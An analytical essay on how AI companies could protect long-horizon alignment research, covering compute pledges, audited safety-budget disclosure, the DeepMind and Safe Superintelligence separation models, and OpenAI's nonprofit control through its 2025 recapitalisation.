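Basing the pledge on current compute stops the share from shrinking as the company grows, and adjusting for performance stops managers from filling the quota with old chips. A quarterly minimum stops them from delaying all the compute until the last year. This minimum could leave some chips idle, but the programme's head could lend them to other teams and recall them at short notice. The programme would have to control the lending, or managers could declare its chips idle whenever they wanted them.

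A sound pledge would name both the team that receives the compute and the purpose it serves. Otherwise, the company could end a pledge to a team by dissolving the team, or managers could stretch the stated purpose, as OpenAI did in 2024. The pledge would also require the company to move the compute to a successor programme after any reorganisation. Someone other than the managers competing for the chips should decide borderline cases.

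Giving a small programme priority in a compute shortage takes little from other users. For example, a company might have 100 units of compute when customers want 60, model development needs 50 and alignment research is due 10. If everyone takes the same proportional cut, alignment gets 8.3 units, customers get 50 and model development gets 41.7. If alignment keeps all 10, customers get 49.1 and model development gets 40.9, so each loses less than 2% of what it would otherwise have received.

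A programme's compute allotment can grow while its share of the company's total falls, so reports would need to give both the allotment and the total, and an outside auditor would have to check them.

Making the company repay missing chips later is a weak remedy for a shortfall, because the same number of chips becomes a smaller share of its fleet as the fleet grows. Five units are 5% of the hypothetical fleet in the first year and 0.2% in the fourth, and researchers cannot recover the lost time. A cash payment to outside alignment researchers would work better, especially if it were tied to the current rental price of the missing compute. Rental prices tend to rise when chips are scarce, so the payment would grow along with the temptation to break the promise.

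Somebody also needs the right to demand that payment. OpenAI made its pledge in a post on its website, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company could have sued to enforce it. A contract with a regulator, a nonprofit or the researchers themselves would give at least one party a legal claim. The contract could still let the company withdraw with a year's notice, so that managers could end a failed programme but could not take its chips as soon as a competitor released a new model.

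Few companies would accept such terms for a fifth of their compute, but they might accept them for a smaller share, which could still provide more compute. In the hypothetical company, an enforceable promise of 5% of the whole fleet would provide 200 unit-years over four years, while a promise of 20 units a year would provide 80 if kept.

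## Dedicated safety budgets and how outsiders could check them

A safety budget is the staff, money or compute that a company devotes to safety work. Even a carefully worded pledge is hard to enforce unless outsiders can see that budget, and AI companies publish very little about it. Anthropic gave a rare figure in September 2026, but it covered only a single week. Two months later, Dean and Larsen proposed a way to publish regular, audited accounts of how a company uses its compute. They designed it to measure capability research, so it would need some changes before outsiders could use it to check whether a company was protecting long-horizon alignment research.

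### Staff, money and compute

A theorist may need little more than a laptop, while training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips and comparatively few people. A company with many safety researchers can therefore devote a small share of its compute to safety and still meet their needs.

Anthropic's spending shows how far the measures can diverge. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went on research compute, $2.7 billion on compute for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these estimates "somewhat speculative" because they rest on press reports. Suppose, for illustration, that safety work took 6% of the spending on research compute and 15% of the spending on staff and everything else. It would then have cost $681 million, or 7% of all spending. The company could truthfully report 6%, 7% or 15% for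 the same programme, depending on which spending it counted.

Each measure can also mislead. Spending includes pay in shares, so a rising share price can increase the safety budget without adding a researcher. Someone with a safety job title may spend most of the year testing the next product. Compute figures miss most theoretical work.

A safety team also needs both researchers and compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling only the number of researchers raises progress by 46%, doubling only the compute raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. The exponents describe AI research in general, and alignment theory would presumably depend less on compute. But if a company reports only its headcount, outsiders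 cannot tell whether its safety researchers have enough compute to test their ideas.

Headcount will probably become a less informative measure of safety effort as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). About 30,000 AI agents were running at once on one internal platform. When agents do the work, how much a team can do depends on its compute, so a safety team with many people but little compute falls further behind.

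### What companies have disclosed

The public figures do not add up to a budget for any company, and they are hard to compare because they describe different things.

| Date | Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% | Promised share of compute "secured to date" |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | About 25 people | Size of the Superalignment team when it closed |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | About 6% | Safety's share of AI research and development compute in one week |
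| 2026 | OpenAI | About 20% | Extra compute needed to monitor certain work |

Stock market listings have made companies publish more about their spending, but not how much they spend on safety. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, listed in January 2026. Epoch AI calculated from their filings that MiniMax spent $142 million of its $314 million in expenses on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million of its $312 million in the first half of that year. Epoch AI's breakdown has no safety category for either company, or for Anthropic.

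Anthropic filed for its own listing on 26 October 2026. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not how much of that total went to safety. The filing's four categories of compute use don't separate safety either, because safety work can fall under any of them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. He put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so one percent of them would be about $8 billion.

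Anthropic has also promised an annual account of its progress towards its public purpose. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress "on faith". The report assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. Solving them matters far more than spending a given amount, but long-horizon research may produce nothing to report for years. During that time, outsiders need to know what the company is putting into the research.

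### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic reported on 17 September 2026 that safety took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. That total excluded the compute used to serve customers, so safety research took a smaller share of the company's compute as a whole. Anthropic also published measurements of how much research its AI did and how well the company oversaw its agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development.

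Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, or about $770 million a week. If half of that went on AI research and development, safety's 6% of the week's research compute would have cost about $23 million. If two-thirds did, it would have cost $31 million. Both figures are probably a little high, since the week came early in a quarter of rapid growth. They are large sums for safety research, but the rest of the week's research compute would have cost $360 million to $480 million under the same assumptions.

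Anthropic used a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to divide up the compute. Park says that for outsiders to check the result, Anthropic would have to publish its category definitions along with the figures, and somebody would have to rerun the classifier on a random sample of the work. Rerunning it would show whether Anthropic had applied its categories consistently, but not whether the categories were sensible or whether the sample came from a complete record.

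If Anthropic counts tests of its next model as safety, much of the 6% may have gone to work it needed for a launch, leaving considerably less for long-horizon research.

A safety team's share of compute may also be low because its work needs less. Training a frontier model takes an unusually large amount of compute, while many safety experiments use finished models or small ones. If a safety team has all the chips it can use, a 6% share doesn't indicate neglect. The number of compute requests that managers turned down would be a better indication, and such refusals are how the shortage at Superalignment became known.

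One week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week. In a week when a large training run brings other research to 94 units, safety's share is 6%. If the run ends and other research falls to 44 units, the share doubles to 12%, although the safety team's work has not changed. A company that published the figure for only one week a year could choose a week when safety's share was high. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and 6% is low enough that it seems unlikely to have been chosen for publicity.

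Park's summary also puts safety's share of AI-led research and development at 12%. If that is right, safety researchers handed over more of their work to AI than their colleagues did. A measurement of safety compute should therefore include the agents that safety teams run as well as the experiments they start.

Publishing an estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in July did not commit Anthropic to maintaining that share. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company discussed reserving compute for safety as one possible use of such measurements, and said it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators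 could at least tell whether the share had fallen since July.

### How verified disclosure would work

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from capability research. This first requires a way to measure how companies allocate compute, which they call verified compute allocation disclosure. A company would start by logging all the compute it uses in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. For each research job, the company would record who owns it, when it ran, what chips it used, and the code and data involved. The log would also link each job to any agent that started it and any jobs or agents it started. Without those links, an auditor might see thousands of small experiments and not know that they all belonged to one effort to improve the next model.

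For customer use, the company logs the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results feed into training. It keeps transcripts unless the customer has an agreement that forbids this. It also links each monitoring job to the work it monitors.

The company next converts its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as one hour of computing on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose a safety team gets 100 hours on H100s while a capability team gets 100 hours on chips that are 2.5 times as powerful. Each team has half the hours, but after conversion the safety team has 100 of the 350 units, or 29%. The adjustment would have mattered at OpenAI, where the Superalignment team reportedly received the company's oldest hardware.

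AI systems and people then sort the jobs into categories, using Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capability research. The company separately estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare chips and new ones it has not yet used.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company. It uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Classifiers that check for misuse take 4%, research with little effect on capabilities takes another 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% is customer use that feeds back into training, which brings the capability total to 66%. If all the research with little effect on capabilities is safety research, safety gets 4% of the company's compute but 5.9% of its research compute, which is very close to Anthropic's figure.

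The company would publish its figures every two weeks or so, along with its methods, its chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, with projects that used more compute proportionally more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then move them as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. They expect this move to make companies do more internal checking, because directors and chief executives would want to be sure they were not signing something false.

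Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the outside auditor's job into two parts: confirming that the compute the auditor can see is used as the company says, and confirming that no other compute is hidden. The random sample that Park describes would help only with the first. To look for hidden compute, an auditor would also need an independent count of the company's chips, including rented ones.

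### Loopholes and the margin of error

Dean and Larsen identify seven ways to cheat, five of which target the logs. The two that worry them most are using compute outside the company and misclassifying capability research. Lifland says outside compute might escape notice if, for example, a company used another developer's models for its research, or ran its own models through what looked like an ordinary customer account and brought the results back in.

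Neither method requires an outright lie. A manager can describe a project's safety benefits and leave out its effect on training. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company is not using outside compute or misclassifying research to reduce its capability total. They accept that executives could still deceive the auditor, and that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

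They argue that their basic method would be too unreliable to enforce a slowdown, because companies under a limit would have a strong motive to cheat. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under such a limit. However, they published the proposal quickly and say in Dean and Larsen's accompanying post that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of 6% might be acceptable for measuring capability research but not for measuring safety research. In the hypothetical company, capability work takes 66% of all compute. If the error amounts to 6 percentage points of the total, the true figure lies between 60% and 72%, and auditors could still tell that the company had not slowed down. But safety research takes only 4%, so with the same error its true share could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. To verify a safety budget, auditors would have to examine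 the jobs in that category much more closely. This would probably be feasible, since there would be far less compute to trace.

The auditor may also see much that the public does not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

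A safety budget should be easier to publish than the evidence METR saw. Competitors would learn little from knowing that 6% of research compute went to safety, and descriptions of safety projects usually reveal less of commercial value than those of training methods. The auditor would still need to see the capability projects, because companies could hide safety's true share by misclassifying them.

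### Which work counts as safety research

Training a model to follow instructions fits the definition of alignment, since it makes the model more likely to do what its user intends. It also makes the model much more useful, and few customers would pay for a model that ignored their instructions. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, this training would count as capability research. That is the right classification for a budget meant to protect long-horizon work, because the company would do the training anyway.

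A different study might use the same model and nearly the same code to test whether the same training still works when people cannot check the model's answers, but its main purpose would be to learn how to supervise later systems. An automatic classifier that looked only at the code could easily put both jobs in the same category, so the log would also need a short statement of what each project was meant to find out, written before the results were in.

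Interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company's safety and interpretability research has both public benefit and "for-profit value". That value may come only from safer models being easier to sell, but some of the research may also make models more powerful. Suppose an interpretability team uses 2 units of compute to study how a model stores facts and finds that a tenth of the training data contributes nothing. Engineers could then remove that data and train the next model faster.

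If auditors then reclassified the team's 2 units as capability research, the safety share would fall because a safety project had produced a useful discovery. A fairer rule would leave the original study under safety and count any work to apply the discovery as capability research. Managers could abuse this rule by starting capability projects under a safety label, so auditors should check whether a team's projects keep producing "unexpected" benefits.

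Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much as capability research than too little. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They reject the simplest such definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capability research, partly because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute to improve safety.

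Westover and Sheffield's caution also suits a minimum safety budget, because a company could not count doubtful cases toward the minimum. But a strict rule has a drawback if the company must also limit its capability research. Interpretability would then compete with model training for the same restricted compute, and managers might prefer safety projects with no practical use. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes sense for slowing AI development, but in a safety budget most alignment theory would go uncounted.

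Classifiers that protect a product, for example by blocking requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, are a simpler case because they plainly serve safety. The compute they need grows with the number of customers. Dean and Larsen list them separately from research, so a busy product doesn't make a research programme look larger than it is.

### Raising the share without new research

The choice of categories can more than triple a reported safety share. If Dean and Larsen's imaginary company has 100 units of compute, 4 go to safety research and 64 to capability research. This example assumes that 2 of the safety units are for long-horizon work and 2 are for tests of the next model, and that 6 of the capability units are for training models to follow instructions.

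| What the company counts as safety | Safety units | Research and safety units | Reported share | Long-horizon units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4 | 68 | 5.9% | 2 |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | 8 | 72 | 11.1% | 2 |
| Safety research, classifiers and instruction training | 14 | 72 | 19.4% | 2 |

The company could announce that safety's share had risen from 6% to 19% without giving long-horizon research any more chips. An auditor who checked only whether the jobs matched the company's definitions would approve all three figures.

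Managers could also move compute from long-horizon research to urgent safety work without changing any definition. If they transferred one of the two long-horizon units to pre-release testing, the reported share would stay the same while long-horizon research lost half its compute. Anthropic made a similar change in May 2026, when it postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September to put the resources into a nearer-term goal that it expected to bring greater safety benefits. The projects included work on isolated computer networks, so they concerned security rather than alignment. Anthropic announced and explained the delay, and its judgement may have been right, but a single figure for all safety work would not have shown the change.

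A company could prevent much of this confusion by reporting long-horizon alignment research separately from pre-release testing and product safeguards, and by recalculating its earlier figures whenever it changed a definition. Dean and Larsen's random sample of projects would be another check. In the imaginary company, about 15 of the 30 projects in the first sample would be long-horizon research. After managers moved one unit to pre-release testing, the expected number would fall to 7 or 8, and anyone who read several reports in a row would probably notice. Theoretical projects use so little compute that they would seldom appear in the sample, so the company would also have to report how many people were working on them.

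## Keeping the whole organisation apart from products: DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

When a company has a safety budget, its managers still decide, project by project, what the money covers. Separating the whole research organisation from the business should reduce this problem, because nobody in the organisation has a product to ship. DeepMind sought this separation as a subsidiary of Google, while Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up, has sought it by not selling anything.

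### What DeepMind asked for

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in 2014 and gave it money and computers that a start-up with hardly any revenue could not have obtained. As conditions of the sale, the founders asked for a ban on military uses of their technology and for an ethics board. In 2019 the Economist's magazine, 1843, reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an agreement putting any AGI that DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. Google never said who sat on the board.

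The agreement mattered only once AGI existed. Before then, the reported terms gave the board no say over how many chips or people DeepMind used for alignment. Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), but it is unclear whether the agreement still applies.

The founders also spent years negotiating for more independence. One of their proposals was to give DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had turned them down and that DeepMind had told its staff the talks were over.

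Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind, and any new structure needed the owner's consent. It also had good commercial reasons to refuse, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and Google would have given up its claim on future profits and probably its power to choose the directors. It had already paid heavily for both. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. The founders' main bargaining power was that they and their researchers might leave, but they could not have taken Google's chips with them.

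Winning the negotiation might not have changed much either. An independent DeepMind would still have needed someone, most likely Google, to pay for its chips and salaries, and a funder can attach conditions to future funding even if it owns no shares.

### From laboratory to product division

Google nevertheless let DeepMind work largely as a research laboratory for nine years. That became harder to justify after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 threatened Google's main business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He moved researchers onto shared code and gave them defined goals, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models had overtaken OpenAI's on benchmarks.

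In Aghion and colleagues' model, a company should treat late-stage research this way, when directing scientists is worth the extra cost. But the merger brought early-stage work under the same management. In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini chatbot app, one of its most important products, into DeepMind, which had once been separate from products. The embargo on some research papers and the reassignment of most of the AlphaFold authors came later.

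In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a memo that Axios published, Kavukcuoglu kept the mission of building AI responsibly but wrote that his primary focus was a clear path to delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap".

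Nolan (2026) reports in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that several engineers feared the long-standing firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Both could be right, since researchers may be free to choose their questions without controlling the chips they need to answer them. Google is clearly under commercial pressure. By Nolan's account, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and Google's best released model trailed those of at least five rivals.

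### DeepMind's safety research without autonomy

DeepMind's alignment research grew after the merger. In August 2024 members of its AGI safety team reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. In April 2025 DeepMind published a long research plan for preventing the misuse and misalignment of AGI. The merger may have helped by putting safety researchers in the same organisation as the people training Gemini. An independent nonprofit would have had to negotiate for access to the model.

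This is reasonable evidence that alignment research can survive inside a division devoted to products, but weaker evidence that it is well protected there. The growth rates measure headcount and predate the 2026 reorganisation, and DeepMind has not published the share of its compute that alignment receives. If Gemini falls further behind, Kavukcuoglu will have more reason to move chips and researchers to it, and no known rule would stop him.

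The ban on military use shows that a buyer can abandon a condition of sale. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. The 2026 essay *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discusses the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind alignment researcher who had tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The essay points out that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen. A subsidiary can hardly sue its owner, so once Google changed its policy, the founders could only persuade, resign or accept the change. Hassabis's part in the 2025 post suggests that he had changed his mind too.

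### How a company with nothing to sell pays its way

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It says that this focus spares it the distraction of product cycles, and that its business model means safety, security and progress are "all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else" until it has built a safe superintelligence, as quoted by Global Village Space.

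The arrangement removes several of the usual sources of product pressure on researchers. SSI has no customers competing for its chips, no launch schedule, and no products to which managers could reassign alignment researchers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the company has removed the easily measured task, since it has no sales growth by which investors could judge it.

Investors pay for everything. The table follows the rounds listed in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026).

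| Date | Amount | Reported valuation of SSI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, from Nvidia | Not disclosed |

These add up to $8 billion, but the true total may be higher. Neither SSI nor the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed the size of the July investment. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) credits the $5 billion figure to Bloomberg and the Financial Times, and cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that SSI had raised $7 billion before that deal. If PitchBook is right, about $4 billion came from rounds missing from the table.

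At the start, SSI's founders had not explained how they would earn a return for investors, or whether the company would cap profits as OpenAI then did (Hetzner, 2024). When SSI raised its first $1 billion, its chief executive told Reuters that a product was probably a few years away, according to *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival*.

Investors can still make large gains on paper before SSI sells anything. If the reported valuations include the new money, the first investors paid $1 billion for 20% of the company. The second round sold 6.25% of SSI to new investors and reduced the first group's stake to 18.75%, which was then worth $6 billion, six times what they had paid seven months earlier. To collect that gain, however, they need somebody to buy their shares in a later funding round, a takeover or a stock market listing. Their patience therefore depends on expecting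 a later buyer to pay more.

Nvidia can also profit by selling processors to SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment this way. Nvidia (2026) announced that the two companies will work together on its present and future computing platforms, using SSI's insights into AI. SSI may therefore have found a commercial use for its research before releasing any of it.

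### Why scaling up weakens the protection

SSI says the Nvidia deal will let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote in a post quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). The research may need larger experiments, but they also mean SSI will have to raise money again sooner.

SSI does not publish its spending, so this example uses a hypothetical laboratory with $8 billion in the bank. If it spends $300 million a year on compute and $200 million on everything else, it can operate for 16 years without raising more. If it used ten times as much compute at the same price per unit, it would spend $3.2 billion a year and run out of money in two and a half years. Cheaper chips would extend this somewhat, but the laboratory would want to raise money well before it ran out. It would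 therefore have to start impressing investors again within about 18 months, whereas at the lower spending rate it could have ignored them for a decade.

A company without revenue also struggles to keep up with rivals that have it. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that SSI's research compute was closer to its rivals' than the companies' fundraising suggested, because the rivals spend so much on serving customers and on research for product features. He is partly right, but Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 alone, more than the $3 billion in total funding that SSI had announced at the time.

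### Sutskever's second thoughts about releasing earlier

In the same interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something before it reached superintelligence. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he saw value in letting people see the effects of powerful AI in the world. He said that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would have to release it gradually, and that the system would keep learning as it worked. He still saw an advantage in staying out of the market, because companies that compete in it face difficult trade-offs. When asked how SSI would make money, he said it was concentrating on research and the answer would emerge later.

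He made his case for gradual release, which resembles OpenAI's, months before the Nvidia deal, so an early product would not by itself show that he had given in to investors. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether he released it because he had changed his mind about safety or because he needed to raise money, since the model, the timing and his explanation could be the same either way.

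Some investors in SSI may be impatient for a product. In August 2026 Globes reported that some were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards one, though it named no source. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said publicly that the company would launch its first model that month. No launch followed, so if investors were pressing for one, SSI resisted them on at least that occasion.

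By October 2026 SSI had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper. FutureSearch put the chance of its releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year at 8%, and the chance of its still having shown the public nothing by the end of 2028 at 42%. SSI has gone more than two years without a product, but this is easier for it than it was for DeepMind, because SSI has no existing business that a rival's launch could threaten.

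### A parent's consent and the next round

DeepMind's founders gave up the right to refuse outside control when they sold the company. SSI's leaders still had that right in June 2025, when Meta reportedly tried to buy the company and they refused. SSI stayed independent, but Gross, one of its founders, then left for Meta.

Google can reorganise DeepMind at any time. SSI's investors may have less day-to-day power, but they can decline to invest again if they dislike the company's plans. Pressure on SSI is therefore likely to come in bursts, when money is short or early investors want to sell. A parent company can be the more patient funder while its other businesses are doing well, and Google funded DeepMind's research for far longer than SSI has existed.

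Some researchers are now trying an arrangement partway between the two. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation for scientific research with AI. Dean said the company might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interest. Google doesn't own Discovery Loop outright but, according to Axios, will invest in it and supply its cloud computing. Google could therefore put pressure on the company through its investment or its supply of computing.

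### Alignment research inside the boundary

Both DeepMind and SSI set out to build extremely capable AI, so separating either organisation from products protects its capability research as well as its alignment research. As a nonprofit, DeepMind might have left the AlphaFold researchers alone, but its leaders could still have moved every alignment researcher to a new game-playing system. In its founding statement, SSI promises to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but does not explain how it will measure whether safety is ahead or what it will do if safety falls behind.

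SSI describes its research as a new direction towards AI that is both powerful and "robustly aligned". Sutskever might therefore argue that the distinction between capability and alignment research makes little sense there, because if one method makes AI both powerful and aligned, the company doesn't have to divide its chips between the two. SSI has published nothing that would let other researchers judge whether its approach does this.

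The word "short-term" also leaves out longer-term commercial pressure. An early discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, asked whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and meant to profit immensely from AGI. A company that expects to earn everything from one product has a strong reason to finish it before its rivals do. Investors will also recognise a more capable model more easily than a better-aligned one, so the need to raise money could pull SSI's researchers towards capability work, much as product launches do elsewhere.

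Such a boundary would protect alignment research in particular only if the organisation also reserved chips and people for it. An investor could ask for that. Nvidia, for example, obtained what it called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research before investing, and it was supplying most of the money for a tenfold increase in compute. It could have required SSI to reserve a minimum share of the new chips for alignment, but the companies' announcement mentions no such condition.

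## Nonprofit control: OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

A nonprofit parent has more reason than an investor to make a laboratory reserve chips for alignment, because it has no owners who expect a return. OpenAI has been headed since 2015 by a nonprofit, whose directors must pursue its stated purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's research soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money.

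OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company, despite a failed attempt to use its power and an abandoned plan to remove that power. The current terms of its control mostly concern board seats and safety decisions. The only claim they create on the company's research resources belongs to the nonprofit.

### Directors, charter and capped returns

Investors normally choose a company's directors and can replace a board that costs them too much money. OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the for-profit subsidiary, so investors could put in billions of dollars without gaining a vote on who ran it.

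Directors who put safety ahead of profit might also fear a lawsuit from shareholders. The subsidiary's legal documents therefore ranked the mission above returns, and OpenAI told investors they would be wise to think of their money as a donation. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, commits the organisation to doing the research needed to make AGI safe but does not specify how much.

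OpenAI also capped returns. Its first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. The cap addressed a future in which AGI earned enormous sums and investors might otherwise push for more profit at any risk. It did little to reduce ordinary product pressure, because an investor who had made 20 times their money could still make 100 and so had good reason to want the next launch on time.

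### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever, made the decision, and they needed nobody else's consent. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

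The directors had the formal authority that the structure was meant to give them, but the staff could resign and Microsoft owned the chips. If the board had held out, it might have kept control of a company with few employees and an unhappy supplier.

Altman's firing is a poor test of whether the nonprofit would defend a research budget. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Altman then rejoined the board. The practical result for Superalignment was that Sutskever lost his board seat.

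### The 2024 plan and the retreat from it

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become an independent public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would keep shares in it and run charitable programmes. SoftBank later made half of a $40 billion investment depend on a restructuring that also lifted the cap on returns.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object to its restructuring. Members of the public usually cannot sue to protect a charity, so a state attorney general represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial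 adviser. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

Outside groups wanted Bonta to go further. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked him to halt the restructuring and have the charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits.

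OpenAI gave way in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it did not accept its critics' case. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta later that month, it complained of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Delaware attributes the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

This retreat is the best evidence that nonprofit law can restrain OpenAI when compliance is expensive. The company had billions of dollars at stake in the restructuring, and two officials it could not dismiss made it change the design. But they were defending the nonprofit's control and its assets, and Jennings did not include how OpenAI divided its chips among the three priorities for her review.

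### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake CalMatters reported was worth $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's value grows tenfold within 15 years. In return, investors' profits were no longer capped.

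A simplified example shows what the foundation exchanged. Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion, and leave out the warrant.

| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part with capped returns | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

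The foundation is far better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful conventional company, but it gave up most of its claim on the extreme outcome that OpenAI designed the profit cap for.

As part of the deal, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever comes first. The agreements with the two states set no comparable spending figure for alignment research. OpenAI needs revenue to pay for the cloud services, so the recapitalisation may have increased commercial pressure even as it strengthened the legal basis for nonprofit control.

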